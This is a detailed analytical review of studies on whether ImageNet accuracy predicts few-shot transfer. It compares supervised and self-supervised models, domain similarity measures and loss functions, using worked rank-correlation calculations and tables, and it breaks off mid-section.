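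The paper also concludes that self-supervised algorithms generalise better. Its best self-supervised model, a small DINO vision transformer, averages 83.3%, while its best supervised model, a small RegNetY, averages 81.5%. DINO leads on all nine datasets except Aircraft. But only three of the 32 self-supervised models beat that RegNetY, and of the 12 that use a standard ResNet-50, only MoCo-v3 beats the supervised ResNet-50, by 0.6 points. The results support choosing a good DINO model, but not the broader conclusion that training without labels generalises better.

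### Does the curve show overfitting to ImageNet?

Luo and colleagues conclude that recent progress in supervised image classification has overfitted to ImageNet, at least where few-shot tasks are concerned. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. On five datasets, few-shot accuracy falls once a supervised model's ImageNet accuracy passes about 77%.
2. The models beyond that point represent the recent progress on ImageNet.
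3. They do worse because their features have become too specialised in ImageNet's classes.
4. Self-supervised models, which didn't learn those classes, show no such fall.

The plots show the first premise directly. The second is roughly right, since ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt all date from 2021 or 2022. The third is an inference. The fourth holds for the self-supervised group as a whole, but not for the larger iBOT and EsViT models.

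"Overfitting" here means that ConvNeXt-L's features may separate ImageNet's thousand classes at the expense of everything else. The term usually describes a model that does well on its training images and badly on new ones, but ConvNeXt-L does very well on ImageNet photographs that it never trained on.

Some of the paper's data support this. The team also built few-shot tasks from ImageNet's validation images, whose classes all the supervised models had learned. On these tasks, mean accuracy rises from 98.1% in the 74–78% band to 98.9% in the top band, while the average over the other nine datasets falls from 80.6% to 78.0%. The newer models have therefore become worse only at tasks with unfamiliar classes, as the overfitting account predicts.

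The cause is still unclear, because the newer models differ from the older ones in architecture, size and training recipe as well as in ImageNet accuracy, and the team didn't vary these one at a time. Kornblith's 16 networks also lay on both sides of the supposed turning point of 77%, yet their transfer accuracy with frozen features kept rising, so passing that point isn't enough to cause a fall. Kornblith and colleagues used a single training recipe and far more labelled images, and either difference might explain why they saw no fall.

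Self-supervised methods may also have been overfitted to ImageNet, through their training settings. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021) compares models pretrained on ImageNet with models pretrained on iNat2021, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and other species. Supervised features were ahead of self-supervised ones after pretraining on iNat2021, and the gap was much larger than after pretraining on ImageNet. One possible explanation given in the paper is that developers had tuned their self-supervised training settings to suit ImageNet. Supervised ImageNet features were also often much better than self-supervised ones, especially on fine-grained datasets, though this finding may be out of date because the study is older than the strongest models in Luo's comparison. The possible tuning to ImageNet is still a reason not to treat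 overfitting as a problem of labels alone.

### More classes, not more images per class

Luo and colleagues ran a separate experiment that suggests why ImageNet accuracy might not predict few-shot accuracy. This time they trained the models themselves, all ResNet-18s, on different portions of ImageNet. They reduced the training set either by keeping all 1,000 classes with fewer images in each or by keeping all the images of fewer classes. They repeated every setting five times with different random selections and tested the models with the nearest-centroid classifier.

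They compared three training methods. The first was ordinary supervised training with cross-entropy. The second, ProtoNet, also uses labels but trains the network on a long series of small nearest-centroid tasks. The third, MoCo-v2, is a self-supervised contrastive method.

For the two methods that use labels, few-shot error fell as a power law in the number of training classes *C*:

$$\text{error} \approx a\,C^{-b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log(\text{error}) \approx \log a - b\log C$$

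The right-hand form is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so one can test for a power law by checking how straight the points are on those axes. Pearson's correlation between the two logarithms was −0.999 for cross-entropy and −0.995 for ProtoNet. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of classes removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If each doubling removed 10%, for example, going from 125 classes to 1,000 (three doublings) would leave 0.9³, or 73%, of the original error.

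More images per class soon stopped helping, so training on all 1,000 classes with a fraction of their images worked nearly as well as training on all of ImageNet. The team suggests that seeing more spaniels helps a network recognise spaniels but may not help much with classes it has never seen, while learning to separate more classes teaches it distinctions that could be useful for new ones. For MoCo-v2, which doesn't use the labels, removing classes and removing images from each class gave similar results, and only the total number of images seemed to matter.

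An earlier study partly agrees. Prato, Guiroy and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for the Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-trained Image Classifiers*, trained networks on 800 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine other datasets. They varied the number of training images *N* while keeping the classes fixed. For a ResNet-18 with a newly trained output layer and one labelled image per class, they fitted the percentage error as

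$$\text{error}(N) = 39.95 + \left(\frac{N}{818{,}000}\right)^{-0.82}$$

With about 64,000 images the formula gives an error of 48.0%, and with sixteen times as many it gives 40.8%. Doubling the number of images again would lower the error by only another 0.4 points, because adding images of the same classes can't bring it below 39.95%. Prato and colleagues also found that few-shot accuracy levels off sooner than ordinary accuracy on the training classes, so at some stage more images still improve ordinary accuracy but hardly change few-shot accuracy.

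The two studies disagree about how many classes can be added before the gains shrink. When Prato and colleagues held the total number of images fixed, the gains from adding ImageNet classes seemed to level off after about 200. In Luo and colleagues' results, the line stays straight up to 1,000 classes. Part of the difference may be that Luo's team added all of a class's images along with the class, so their line combines the effects of more classes and more images. That can't fully explain the difference, because they also found that, for the same amount of data, adding classes helped far more than adding images per class. They repeated each setting five times, which makes their result somewhat more convincing, but how much it helps to go from 200 classes to 1,000 remains uncertain.

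All 35 supervised models in the ImageNet comparison learned the same 1,000 classes. Their developers raised ImageNet accuracy by getting the networks to separate those classes better. If the number of classes limits few-shot accuracy, one would expect it to level off while ImageNet accuracy keeps rising, but the limit would not explain a fall in few-shot accuracy.

Adding training data sometimes lowered few-shot accuracy. On Omniglot's handwritten characters and ISIC's skin lesions, error first fell and then rose as the training set grew, especially for supervised methods. Omniglot isn't inherently hard, since a small ProtoNet trained on other Omniglot characters gets close to zero error. Luo and colleagues think that as a network trains on more of ImageNet, the knowledge it gains fits these two datasets less and less well.

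The same experiment weakens their claim that self-supervised models generalise better. With the same architecture and data, cross-entropy training gained more from additional data than MoCo-v2 did. The gap seemed largest on Aircraft, Birds, Fungi and VGG Flower, four of the five datasets where the newest supervised models do worse. This suggests that labels by themselves don't ruin features for fine-grained tasks.

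### Why a handful of labels could be a special case

*Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) gives one common explanation of why few-shot tasks are different. The test classes are new, and supervised training fits the features to the structure of the training classes, a problem known as supervision collapse. The paper's own few-shot method, which used small training sets, worked significantly better with self-supervised pretraining that filled in hidden parts of images than with supervised pretraining. The MAE models in Luo's comparison learned from a similar task but came last, so pretraining on such a task doesn't guarantee features that suit a nearest-centroid classifier.

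New classes can't be the whole explanation either, because most of the classes in Kornblith's target datasets were also new to the networks. The clearer difference is the number of labels. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled images can learn which features matter for the new task and ignore the rest, but one trained on 25 images has to rely on the features roughly as they are.

Suppose two leaf diseases differ by 1 on a feature that responds to lesions. Another feature responds to the background, has the same average for both diseases, and varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 3. A nearest-centroid classifier weights each feature by the difference between the two centroids. With *K* images per class, the chance difference on the background feature has a standard deviation of

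$$3\sqrt{2/K}$$

For *K* = 5 this is 1.9, so the useless feature typically gets more weight than the useful one. For *K* = 500 it is 0.19, so the useless feature does little harm. A network with many strong features of this kind could do well with plenty of labels but badly with five.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy*, found this problem in real models. In few-shot tasks, using only the most useful 1–5% of a model's features often gave accuracy at least as high as using all of them, though the effect shrank as the number of labelled images grew. They call the underlying problem channel bias, meaning that a network gives large values to the features that mattered in its original training, whether or not they matter in the new task.

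To test this, they applied a fixed function to every feature value λ before classification:

$$\phi(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\left[\ln(1/\lambda+1)\right]^{1.3}}$$

The function brings large and small values closer together. It turns 0.3 and 0.01, a ratio of 30, into about 0.61 and 0.14, a ratio of 4.4. It uses no information about the new task, yet it improved 5-way 5-shot accuracy on almost every dataset that differed from the training data. For a supervised ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy rose by 5.3 points on Omniglot and 2.5 on Aircraft, but fell by 0.4 on MSCOCO.

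This is good evidence that few-shot tasks expose a weakness that matters less when there are many labels. It doesn't explain why the relation would fail only for supervised models, because the function helped the self-supervised MoCo-v2 more on most datasets. With the same architecture, MoCo-v2 gained 15.8 points on Omniglot and 8.8 on Aircraft. If anything, its features were weighted less well for the new tasks than the supervised models' features were.

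A simpler reason for the contrast may be that the ImageNet score measures different things in the two groups. For a supervised model, it measures how well the model does the task it was trained for. A self-supervised model never learned ImageNet's classes, so its score measures how well its features separate classes it wasn't trained to separate, which is close to what a few-shot task requires.

### Later evidence

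A limited search of the literature up to 2026 found no direct replication of the ImageNet comparison. The closest follow-up, with the same lead author, is *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They tested ten pretrained models on a new benchmark of ten datasets, with 600 tasks per dataset and at most ten labelled images per class. They fine-tuned each whole network and averaged the predictions from a range of training settings, because there were too few labels to set some aside for choosing between settings.

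Six of the ten models had learned from the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, and variants of all six also appear in the 2023 comparison:

| Model | Labels in pretraining | 2023: nearest centroid | 2026: full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | 79.3 | 68.9 |
| Swin-B | yes | 79.3 | 77.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | yes | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| MAE ViT-B | no | 46.8 | 77.4 |
| EsViT Swin-B | no | 77.8 | 77.7 |
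| iBOT ViT-B | no | 80.2 | 78.0 |

The two columns use different datasets and tasks, so only the order within each column is comparable. In 2026, five of the six models, both supervised and self-supervised, score within 0.6 points of each other, which is less than the margin of error. MAE has by far the lowest ImageNet score of the three self-supervised models but does about as well as the others. ResNet-50 has the lowest ImageNet score of the three supervised models and comes last by a wide margin, although in 2023 it tied with Swin-B and beat ConvNeXt-B.

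Six models are too few to establish a trend, and the paper's main text doesn't test for one between ImageNet accuracy and few-shot performance. But for these six, ImageNet accuracy is a misleading predictor of few-shot performance for MAE, a self-supervised model, and correctly predicts poor performance for ResNet-50, a supervised one. Luo, Zhang and colleagues attribute ResNet-50's low score to its older training recipe, which lacks most of the techniques the other models' developers used.

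## The case that similarity to ImageNet decides, with or without labels

A third view is that the new images' similarity to ImageNet matters more than how the model was trained. ImageNet accuracy measures how well a model recognises animals and objects in photographs, so it should predict performance well on similar photographs but poorly on satellite images, skin lesions or X-rays. If so, it should stop predicting performance for self-supervised models too once the images are unusual enough. Luo and colleagues could easily have missed such a failure, because they left all four datasets of the cross-domain benchmark out of their self-supervised comparison.

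### Thirteen self-supervised models on 40 tasks

Ericsson and colleagues did include those four datasets. Their 13 self-supervised models are all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, but differ in training method, length and augmentation. Their linear-classifier scores on ImageNet range from 59.5% to 75.3%. For comparison, the team added one supervised ResNet-50, which scores 77.2%.

The 40 tasks include classification with thousands of labelled images, few-shot classification, finding objects in a scene, estimating the slope of surfaces and labelling every pixel. For the few-shot tasks, the team used a nearest-centroid classifier on 14 datasets and drew 600 tasks from each. Ten come from Kornblith's collection and are mostly ordinary photographs, and the other four are the cross-domain benchmark. The main results are for 5-way 20-shot tasks.

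ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with performance on tasks with many labelled examples, less on few-shot tasks, and least on tasks other than classification. PCL-v1, one of the weakest models at classification, came first at labelling pixels. Within few-shot classification, Ericsson and colleagues describe the correlation as fairly strong for ordinary photographs, weaker for CropDiseases, EuroSAT and ChestX, and absent for ISIC's skin lesions.

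The supervised model's results also depend on the dataset. It came first on eight of the ten sets of ordinary photographs, sometimes by a wide margin. On Cars it reached 82.7%, against 71.0% for BYOL, the best self-supervised model. On the four distant datasets, between six and ten of the 13 self-supervised models beat it:

| Dataset (5-way 20-shot) | Supervised | Best self-supervised | Self-supervised models ahead |
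|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 93.1 | 96.6 | 6 of 13 |
| EuroSAT | 88.4 | 92.0 | 6 of 13 |
| ISIC | 48.8 | 53.8 | 8 of 13 |
| ChestX | 29.3 | 31.5 | 10 of 13 |

Of the 14 models, the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy is usually the best choice for ordinary photographs but a mediocre one for unusual images. Because this is only one supervised model, its results can't show whether ImageNet accuracy ranks supervised models correctly.

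### Ranking the same models on satellite images and skin lesions

A reader can check the contrast between EuroSAT and ISIC by hand from the published accuracies. This involves ranking the 13 self-supervised models by accuracy on each of ImageNet, EuroSAT and ISIC, with 1 for the best, and then, for EuroSAT and ISIC separately, squaring the difference *d* between each model's ImageNet rank and its rank on that dataset.

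| Model | ImageNet accuracy (rank) | EuroSAT accuracy (rank) | *d*² | ISIC accuracy (rank) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 75.3 (1) | 91.99 (2) | 1 | 47.08 (11) | 100 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 75.2 (2) | 92.02 (1) | 1 | 49.91 (8) | 36 |
| BYOL | 74.3 (3) | 89.62 (4) | 1 | 53.76 (2) | 1 |
| InfoMin | 73.0 (4) | 86.76 (10) | 36 | 48.21 (10) | 36 |
| SeLa-v2 | 71.8 (5) | 88.34 (7) | 4 | 48.43 (9) | 16 |
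| SimCLR-v2 | 71.7 (6) | 91.05 (3) | 9 | 53.15 (4) | 4 |
| MoCo-v2 | 71.1 (7) | 88.92 (6) | 1 | 52.39 (6) | 1 |
| SimCLR-v1 | 69.3 (8) | 89.38 (5) | 9 | 53.00 (5) | 9 |
| PCL-v2 | 67.6 (9) | 87.94 (8) | 1 | 44.40 (12) | 9 |
| PIRL | 61.7 (10) | 87.06 (9) | 1 | 53.24 (3) | 49 |
| PCL-v1 | 61.5 (11) | 75.19 (13) | 4 | 38.01 (13) | 4 |
| MoCo-v1 | 60.6 (12) | 86.55 (11) | 1 | 53.79 (1) | 121 |
| InsDis | 59.5 (13) | 86.52 (12) | 1 | 52.19 (7) | 36 |
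| **Sum** | | | **70** | | **422** |

When there are no ties, the rank correlation simplifies to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With *n* = 13, the denominator is 13 × 168 = 2,184, which gives 1 − 420/2,184 ≈ 0.81 for EuroSAT and 1 − 2,532/2,184 ≈ −0.16 for ISIC.

On EuroSAT, only InfoMin ranks very differently than it does on ImageNet, and it contributes more than half of the sum. On ISIC, the second-worst model on ImageNet comes first and the best comes eleventh. The top seven models on ISIC are within 1.6 points of each other, so their exact order is partly chance, but SwAV's 6.7-point deficit isn't. With only thirteen models, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the ISIC figure runs from −0.7 to 0.4, so the data don't rule out a modest positive relation.

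### The other twelve datasets

If similarity to ImageNet decided the matter, the correlation should fall steadily as the images become stranger. The same calculation for all 14 datasets gives a different picture:

| Ordinary photographs | Rank correlation | Cross-domain benchmark | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 0.84 | CropDiseases | 0.86 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.82 | EuroSAT | 0.81 |
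| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 0.81 | ChestX | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | ISIC | −0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | | |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.74 | | |
| Textures | 0.68 | | |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.67 | | |
| Flowers | 0.65 | | |
| FGVC Aircraft | 0.35 | | |

Twelve of the 14 values lie between 0.65 and 0.86, and with only 13 models the differences among those twelve mean very little. The highest value belongs to a dataset that is distant from ImageNet. ChestX consists of grey chest X-rays, which never appear in ImageNet, yet its value is higher than the one for flowers. ImageNet accuracy predicts the order of the models much better on satellite images than on photographs of aircraft.

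This pattern looks less gradual than the one Ericsson and colleagues describe, possibly because they also used Pearson's *r*. PCL-v1 comes last on all four distant datasets, often by a long way, although two other models have lower ImageNet accuracy. An outlier like that can change Pearson's *r* a lot, but how far it falls behind the other models doesn't affect a ranking.

ISIC therefore needs a separate explanation. Ericsson and colleagues suggest that skin lesions are the least like ImageNet's objects because they have texture but no clear structure, whereas an X-ray still shows a body with recognisable parts. That would explain the ChestX result. It fits less well with the Textures dataset, where the correlation is 0.68, although its photographs show patterned surfaces, such as woven or striped ones, which have more structure than a lesion.

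Colour seems a less likely explanation. The team reconstructed images from each model's features and found that the supervised model kept colour better, probably because self-supervised training distorts colours so heavily. They warn against using self-supervised features where colour is critical. But eight of the 13 self-supervised models beat the supervised one on ISIC, whose images are in colour. All 13 were trained with colour distortion, so the distortion can't easily explain the differences between them.

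The training method may matter more. Five of the 13 models (SwAV, DeepCluster-v2, SeLa-v2 and the two PCL models) learned by clustering, in which the training program sorts images with similar features into groups and the network learns to match images to their groups. On ISIC, they take five of the last six places, and the supervised model's 48.8% would put it among them. Grouping images is a little like labeling them by class, and both could teach a network to ignore differences within a group that help tell lesions apart. This is a guess from five models, and InfoMin, which doesn't use clustering, does just as badly. But if it's right, the ranking fails on ISIC partly because of how the top ImageNet models were trained and partly because the images are unlike ImageNet's.

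### A stronger claim from fewer models

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) go further in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Methods Perform in Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning?*, concluding that a self-supervised method's performance on images like its training images has "little correlation" with its performance on a different kind of image.

Their main experiment used miniImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes of 600 images each. They trained small ResNet-10 networks on 64 of the classes in three ways: with labels, without labels, and with a multi-task method that predicts both an image's label and how far it has been rotated. They then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features for each 5-way 5-shot task.

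| Test images | Supervised | Multi-task | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet (20 new classes) | 74.2 | 74.8 | 59.5 |
| CropDiseases | 85.4 | 80.4 | 88.1 |
| EuroSAT | 78.6 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| ISIC | 43.1 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| ChestX | 25.5 | 23.9 | 26.8 |

The self-supervised network scores almost 15 points below the supervised one on miniImageNet but above it on all four distant datasets, though its lead on ISIC is within the margin of error. Both networks have the same architecture, training images and augmentation. The ranking of a supervised and a self-supervised model on ImageNet-like images therefore may not hold on other images.

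However, the order of the table's three training methods on the distant datasets is the exact reverse of their order on miniImageNet, which is a rank correlation of −1 rather than a weak correlation. With only three methods, an exact reversal would occur one time in six if the two orders were unrelated. The reversal also depends on the classifier. With logistic regression in place of the linear classifier, which Zhang and colleagues trained by a different procedure, the multi-task network comes first on ISIC.

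The experiment also has only one self-supervised model, so it can't compare self-supervised models with each other. ImageNet accuracy could rank all of those models correctly even if a supervised model with a much higher score could do worse than many of them on satellite images. The miniImageNet row reports few-shot accuracy on new classes, which differs from ImageNet accuracy.

A second experiment comes closer to the question. Zhang and colleagues tested six self-supervised ResNet-50s trained on the whole of ImageNet, and five of them use methods that Ericsson's team also tested. Taking the ImageNet scores from Ericsson's study and the 5-shot nearest-centroid results from Zhang's gives this comparison:

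| Model | ImageNet | EuroSAT | CropDiseases | ISIC | ChestX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMin | 73.0 | 86.3 | 89.7 | 40.7 | 24.5 |
| MoCo-v2 | 71.1 | 85.3 | 89.8 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| PIRL | 61.7 | 83.1 | 88.1 | 45.3 | 25.8 |
| MoCo-v1 | 60.6 | 82.5 | 88.6 | 45.3 | 26.0 |
| InsDis | 59.5 | 81.9 | 88.7 | 43.8 | 25.3 |

The five models rank in the same order on EuroSAT as on ImageNet. On ISIC and ChestX the order is closer to the reverse, although the ChestX scores span only 1.5 points and are close to chance. Five models are too few to settle much, and they aren't an independent sample. But the contrast between satellite images and skin lesions appears again, which suggests that "little correlation" is too sweeping.

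Details of the set-up also affect the results. InfoMin reaches 86.3% on 5-shot EuroSAT tasks here but 81.7% in Ericsson's study, a gap larger than most differences between models.

Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal with an idea close to supervision collapse. A supervised loss pulls all images of a class together, so the network learns to ignore differences within the class that may matter for other kinds of images. In two-dimensional plots of the features, the supervised ResNet-50 forms tight clusters for new miniImageNet classes, while a ResNet-50 trained with SimSiam, a self-supervised method, separates the EuroSAT classes better. These plots discard most of the information in the features, so they illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

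The finding also matters for developers, who often use accuracy on held-out classes from the training dataset to decide when to stop training or which version of a model to keep. If that accuracy doesn't predict accuracy on different images, they may keep the wrong version.

### Measuring similarity instead of assuming it

So far "similar to ImageNet" has rested on judgement, as in Guo and colleagues' ordering of their four datasets. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty*, used a formula. They ran both datasets through a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, averaged the feature vectors of each class, and calculated

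$$\text{similarity}=e^{-0.01\,\mathrm{EMD}},\qquad \mathrm{EMD}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}}$$

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the average of ImageNet class *i* and that of new class *j*. EMD stands for earth mover's distance. If each ImageNet class is a pile of earth and each new class is a hole, each sized by its number of images, then *f*ᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pile *i* to hole *j* under the plan that minimizes the average distance the earth travels. The EMD is that minimum average distance.

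They also defined few-shot difficulty as *e*^(−0.01*A*). To find *A*, they trained a model on 20% of the new dataset, with labels, and measured its percentage accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks. Difficulty is meant to capture how hard the classes are to tell apart even for a model trained on the same kind of image. Accuracy was 99.5% on CropDiseases, which gives a difficulty of 0.37, and 39.2% on ChestX, which gives 0.68.

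The study then compares a ResNet-18 pretrained with labels on ImageNet to one pretrained without labels on that same 20% of the new dataset alone, often only a few thousand images. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy. The self-supervised method is SimCLR except on ChestX, where it is BYOL.

| Dataset | Similarity to ImageNet | Difficulty | Supervised, ImageNet | Self-supervised, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
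| Places (scenes) | 0.834 | 0.44 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.828 | 0.53 | 83.9 | 47.4 |
| Cars | 0.818 | 0.48 | 66.4 | 44.6 |
| Plantae (plants) | 0.816 | 0.48 | 63.2 | 60.1 |
| EuroSAT | 0.805 | 0.38 | 84.7 | 94.1 |
| CropDiseases | 0.803 | 0.37 | 92.8 | 97.5 |
| ISIC | 0.801 | 0.57 | 44.1 | 47.9 |
| ChestX | 0.800 | 0.68 | 25.5 | 28.4 |

Similarity to ImageNet explains part of the pattern, since the self-supervised model wins on all four distant datasets and loses on three of the four closer ones. But it is slightly ahead on Places, the most similar dataset, and loses by more than 36 points on birds, the next most similar. Oh and colleagues conclude that similarity alone isn't enough to choose a pretraining method. Within each group of four, the self-supervised model does relatively better on easier datasets. They measure this as the share of the supervised model's errors that the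 self-supervised model removes, which is 65% on CropDiseases and 4% on ChestX. In both groups, ranking the datasets by this share gives the same order as ranking them by ease, which is unlikely to be chance, though it rests on eight datasets.

The practical lesson for the pathologist might be to collect more photographs without labelling them. In further experiments by Oh and colleagues, SimCLR trained on only 5% of CropDiseases, about 2,200 images, still beat the supervised ImageNet model.

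The study doesn't test whether ImageNet accuracy predicts few-shot performance, because it doesn't compare models with different ImageNet scores. Its self-supervised models were also trained on images from the new dataset, an advantage that downloaded models don't have. But its similarity measurements can be compared with the rank correlations from Ericsson's data. CropDiseases and ISIC have almost the same similarity, 0.803 and 0.801, but rank correlations of 0.86 and −0.16. Difficulty separates those two datasets better, but ChestX is harder than ISIC and has a correlation of 0.71, so neither measure explains where the ImageNet ranking fails.

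The similarity measure also depends on the network used to calculate it. With two vision transformers in place of the ResNet-101, birds fall from second to fifth in similarity to ImageNet, and EuroSAT rises to second or third. A ResNet-101 puts EuroSAT closer to ImageNet than CropDiseases, the opposite of Guo and colleagues' order. So anyone who wants to use the ImageNet score only for "similar" images has no settled way to identify them.

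### How far this limits the self-supervised finding

None of these results contradicts the finding that ImageNet accuracy predicts few-shot performance for self-supervised models. Luo and colleagues measured a larger shift from the training data for ISIC (0.205) and ChestX (0.186) than for any of the nine datasets behind that finding, the highest of which is Traffic Signs (0.150). The correlation is clearly positive on most of the datasets that Ericsson and colleagues tested. Aircraft fits this pattern poorly in both studies, and in Luo's, the EsViT model that ranks first on ImageNet does very badly on it.

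A ranking by ImageNet accuracy can work well on average and still fail on a particular dataset. SwAV is the best of Ericsson's 13 models on ImageNet. With five labelled images per class, it scores 93.5% on CropDiseases, only 0.1 points below the best of the 13. But it scores 39.7% on ISIC, where MoCo-v1 scores 44.4%, and 46.2% on Aircraft, where BYOL scores 53.9%. The ranking is probably reliable enough for choosing a model for crop diseases but not for skin lesions, and a dermatologist might not know this without labelled images to test it on.

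The 13 models are also fairly old, and none is a vision transformer like the DINO models that did best in Luo's comparison. Results from these 13 can't show whether the ranking still predicts few-shot performance among the strongest recent models, and Luo's data suggest that it doesn't.

The similarity view has less support for supervised models. Ericsson's study includes only one, and Oh's compares pretraining methods rather than models with different ImageNet scores. Luo's results partly fit the view, because few-shot accuracy on MSCOCO held up among the best ImageNet models. But birds are the second most similar dataset to ImageNet by Oh's main measure, and the supervised models with the highest ImageNet accuracy still did worse on birds than those just below them. Low similarity therefore can't be the only reason ImageNet accuracy fails to predict few-shot accuracy.

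## Whether labels or training recipes break the relation for supervised models

All the supervised models in Luo and colleagues' comparison learned the same ImageNet labels, but their developers may have trained them quite differently. Either the labels or the training could explain why the models with the highest ImageNet accuracy did worse on few-shot tasks. Perhaps any network that learns a thousand fixed classes loses details it would need to recognize new ones, and loses more of them the better it learns. Or perhaps the labels are harmless, and the damage comes from particular techniques that developers added to gain the last point or two of ImageNet accuracy.

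If labels break the relation, ImageNet accuracy should predict transfer poorly even among supervised models trained with the same recipe. If differences in training recipe break it, accuracy should predict transfer well among models that share a recipe and poorly when recipes are mixed.

### The same networks with two sets of weights

Kornblith and colleagues found the second pattern unexpectedly. When they tested frozen features from publicly available weights for their 16 networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy was 0.37, which wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). The best public features came from a ResNet-152 with 76.8% ImageNet accuracy, although the public NASNet-A Large reached 82.7%. When they retrained all the networks with one recipe, the correlation rose to 0.99. The difference between the two correlations is statistically significant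 (*p* < 0.0001), and the architectures and labels were the same both times.

The team traced the gap to four choices in the recipe for Inception networks, which the developers of several other networks had copied:

- Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other classes.
- Dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero at each training step, so the output layer can't rely too heavily on any of them.
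- An auxiliary head is a second output layer, attached partway through the network during training.
- Batch normalisation gives each feature a standard spread within a batch and then usually multiplies it by a learned scale parameter. The Inception recipe left out that parameter.

Training choices such as label smoothing, dropout and an auxiliary head changed an Inception network's ImageNet accuracy by only about a point. But they changed its transfer accuracy by about as much as the difference between the worst and best of the 16 architectures when all used the settings that transferred better. Developers had a reason to use label smoothing, dropout and an auxiliary head, since together they raised Inception-ResNet v2 from 80.3% to 81.4% on ImageNet.

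Some regularisation helps. Removing weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, substantially lowered accuracy on ImageNet and on every target dataset except Aircraft. The regularised networks' features were often better earlier in training, but on most datasets the best unregularised version still beat every regularised one, so training for too long doesn't fully explain their weaker features.

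This is strong evidence that differences in recipe can hide the relation even when all the models learn the same labels. It isn't evidence about few-shot tasks, because the classifiers learned from at least 2,040 labelled images.

### Nine losses on one architecture

A follow-up with the same lead author kept the architecture fixed and changed the loss. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with softmax cross-entropy and with eight alternatives, eight times each. Some of the alternatives keep softmax cross-entropy and add a regulariser. Label smoothing, for instance, replaces the target *t*ₖ for class *k*, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with

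$$t'_k=(1-\alpha)\,t_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With *K* = 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001.

Cosine softmax makes a larger change. An ordinary output layer gives class *k* the score *w*ₖ·*x* + *b*ₖ, where *x* is the image's feature vector, *w*ₖ the weights for that class and *b*ₖ an offset. Cosine softmax ignores the lengths of the vectors and uses only the angle between them:

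$$\text{score}_k=\frac{\cos(w_k,x)}{\tau}+b_k$$

The constant τ, called the temperature, determines how small that angle must be. Suppose the offsets are zero and an image's features are at right angles to the weights of the 999 wrong classes. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class then requires a cosine of 0.09 (an angle of 85 degrees) if τ is 0.01, but 0.73 (43 degrees) if τ is 0.08. A higher temperature therefore forces the features of all the images in a class towards one direction, and so towards each other.

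The table shows the averages for each loss. Higher class separation means that the features cluster more tightly within each ImageNet class.

| Loss | ImageNet (output layer) | Class separation | Cars, linear classifier | Cars, nearest neighbours | Pets, linear classifier | Cars, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 28.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 27.3 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
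| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 26.7 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 | 27.8 | 92.6 | 91.2 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 | 24.1 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| Extra weight decay on the output layer | 77.7 | 0.572 | 50.3 | 24.4 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 22.4 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 19.0 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
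| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 84.7 | 91.4 |

Cosine softmax scores 0.9 points higher than plain softmax cross-entropy on ImageNet but 23.6 points lower on Cars with a linear classifier. From the table's figures for the nine losses, linear-classifier accuracy on Cars has a rank correlation of −0.21 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.93 with class separation. The team also reports a correlation of −0.93 between class separation and average transfer accuracy over eight datasets.

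Fine-tuning removes nearly all of the difference on Cars. Networks trained with different losses have very similar early layers and differ only in about the last third of their layers, which fine-tuning changes considerably anyway.

The pattern extends beyond ResNet-50 and ordinary photographs. With an Inception v3, cosine softmax again raised ImageNet accuracy, from 78.6% to 78.9%, but lowered accuracy on Cars from 64.4% to 38.0%. The team also trained linear classifiers on the ResNet-50 features to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. On the larger of the two test sets, plain softmax cross-entropy was significantly better than every alternative for four conditions and tied for best on the fifth.

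All nine losses lie within a point of each other on ImageNet, so no correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer could be very reliable here. The more important finding is how much transfer can change while ImageNet accuracy barely moves. The team's experiment with the temperature of cosine softmax shows this more directly, because it changes only one setting:

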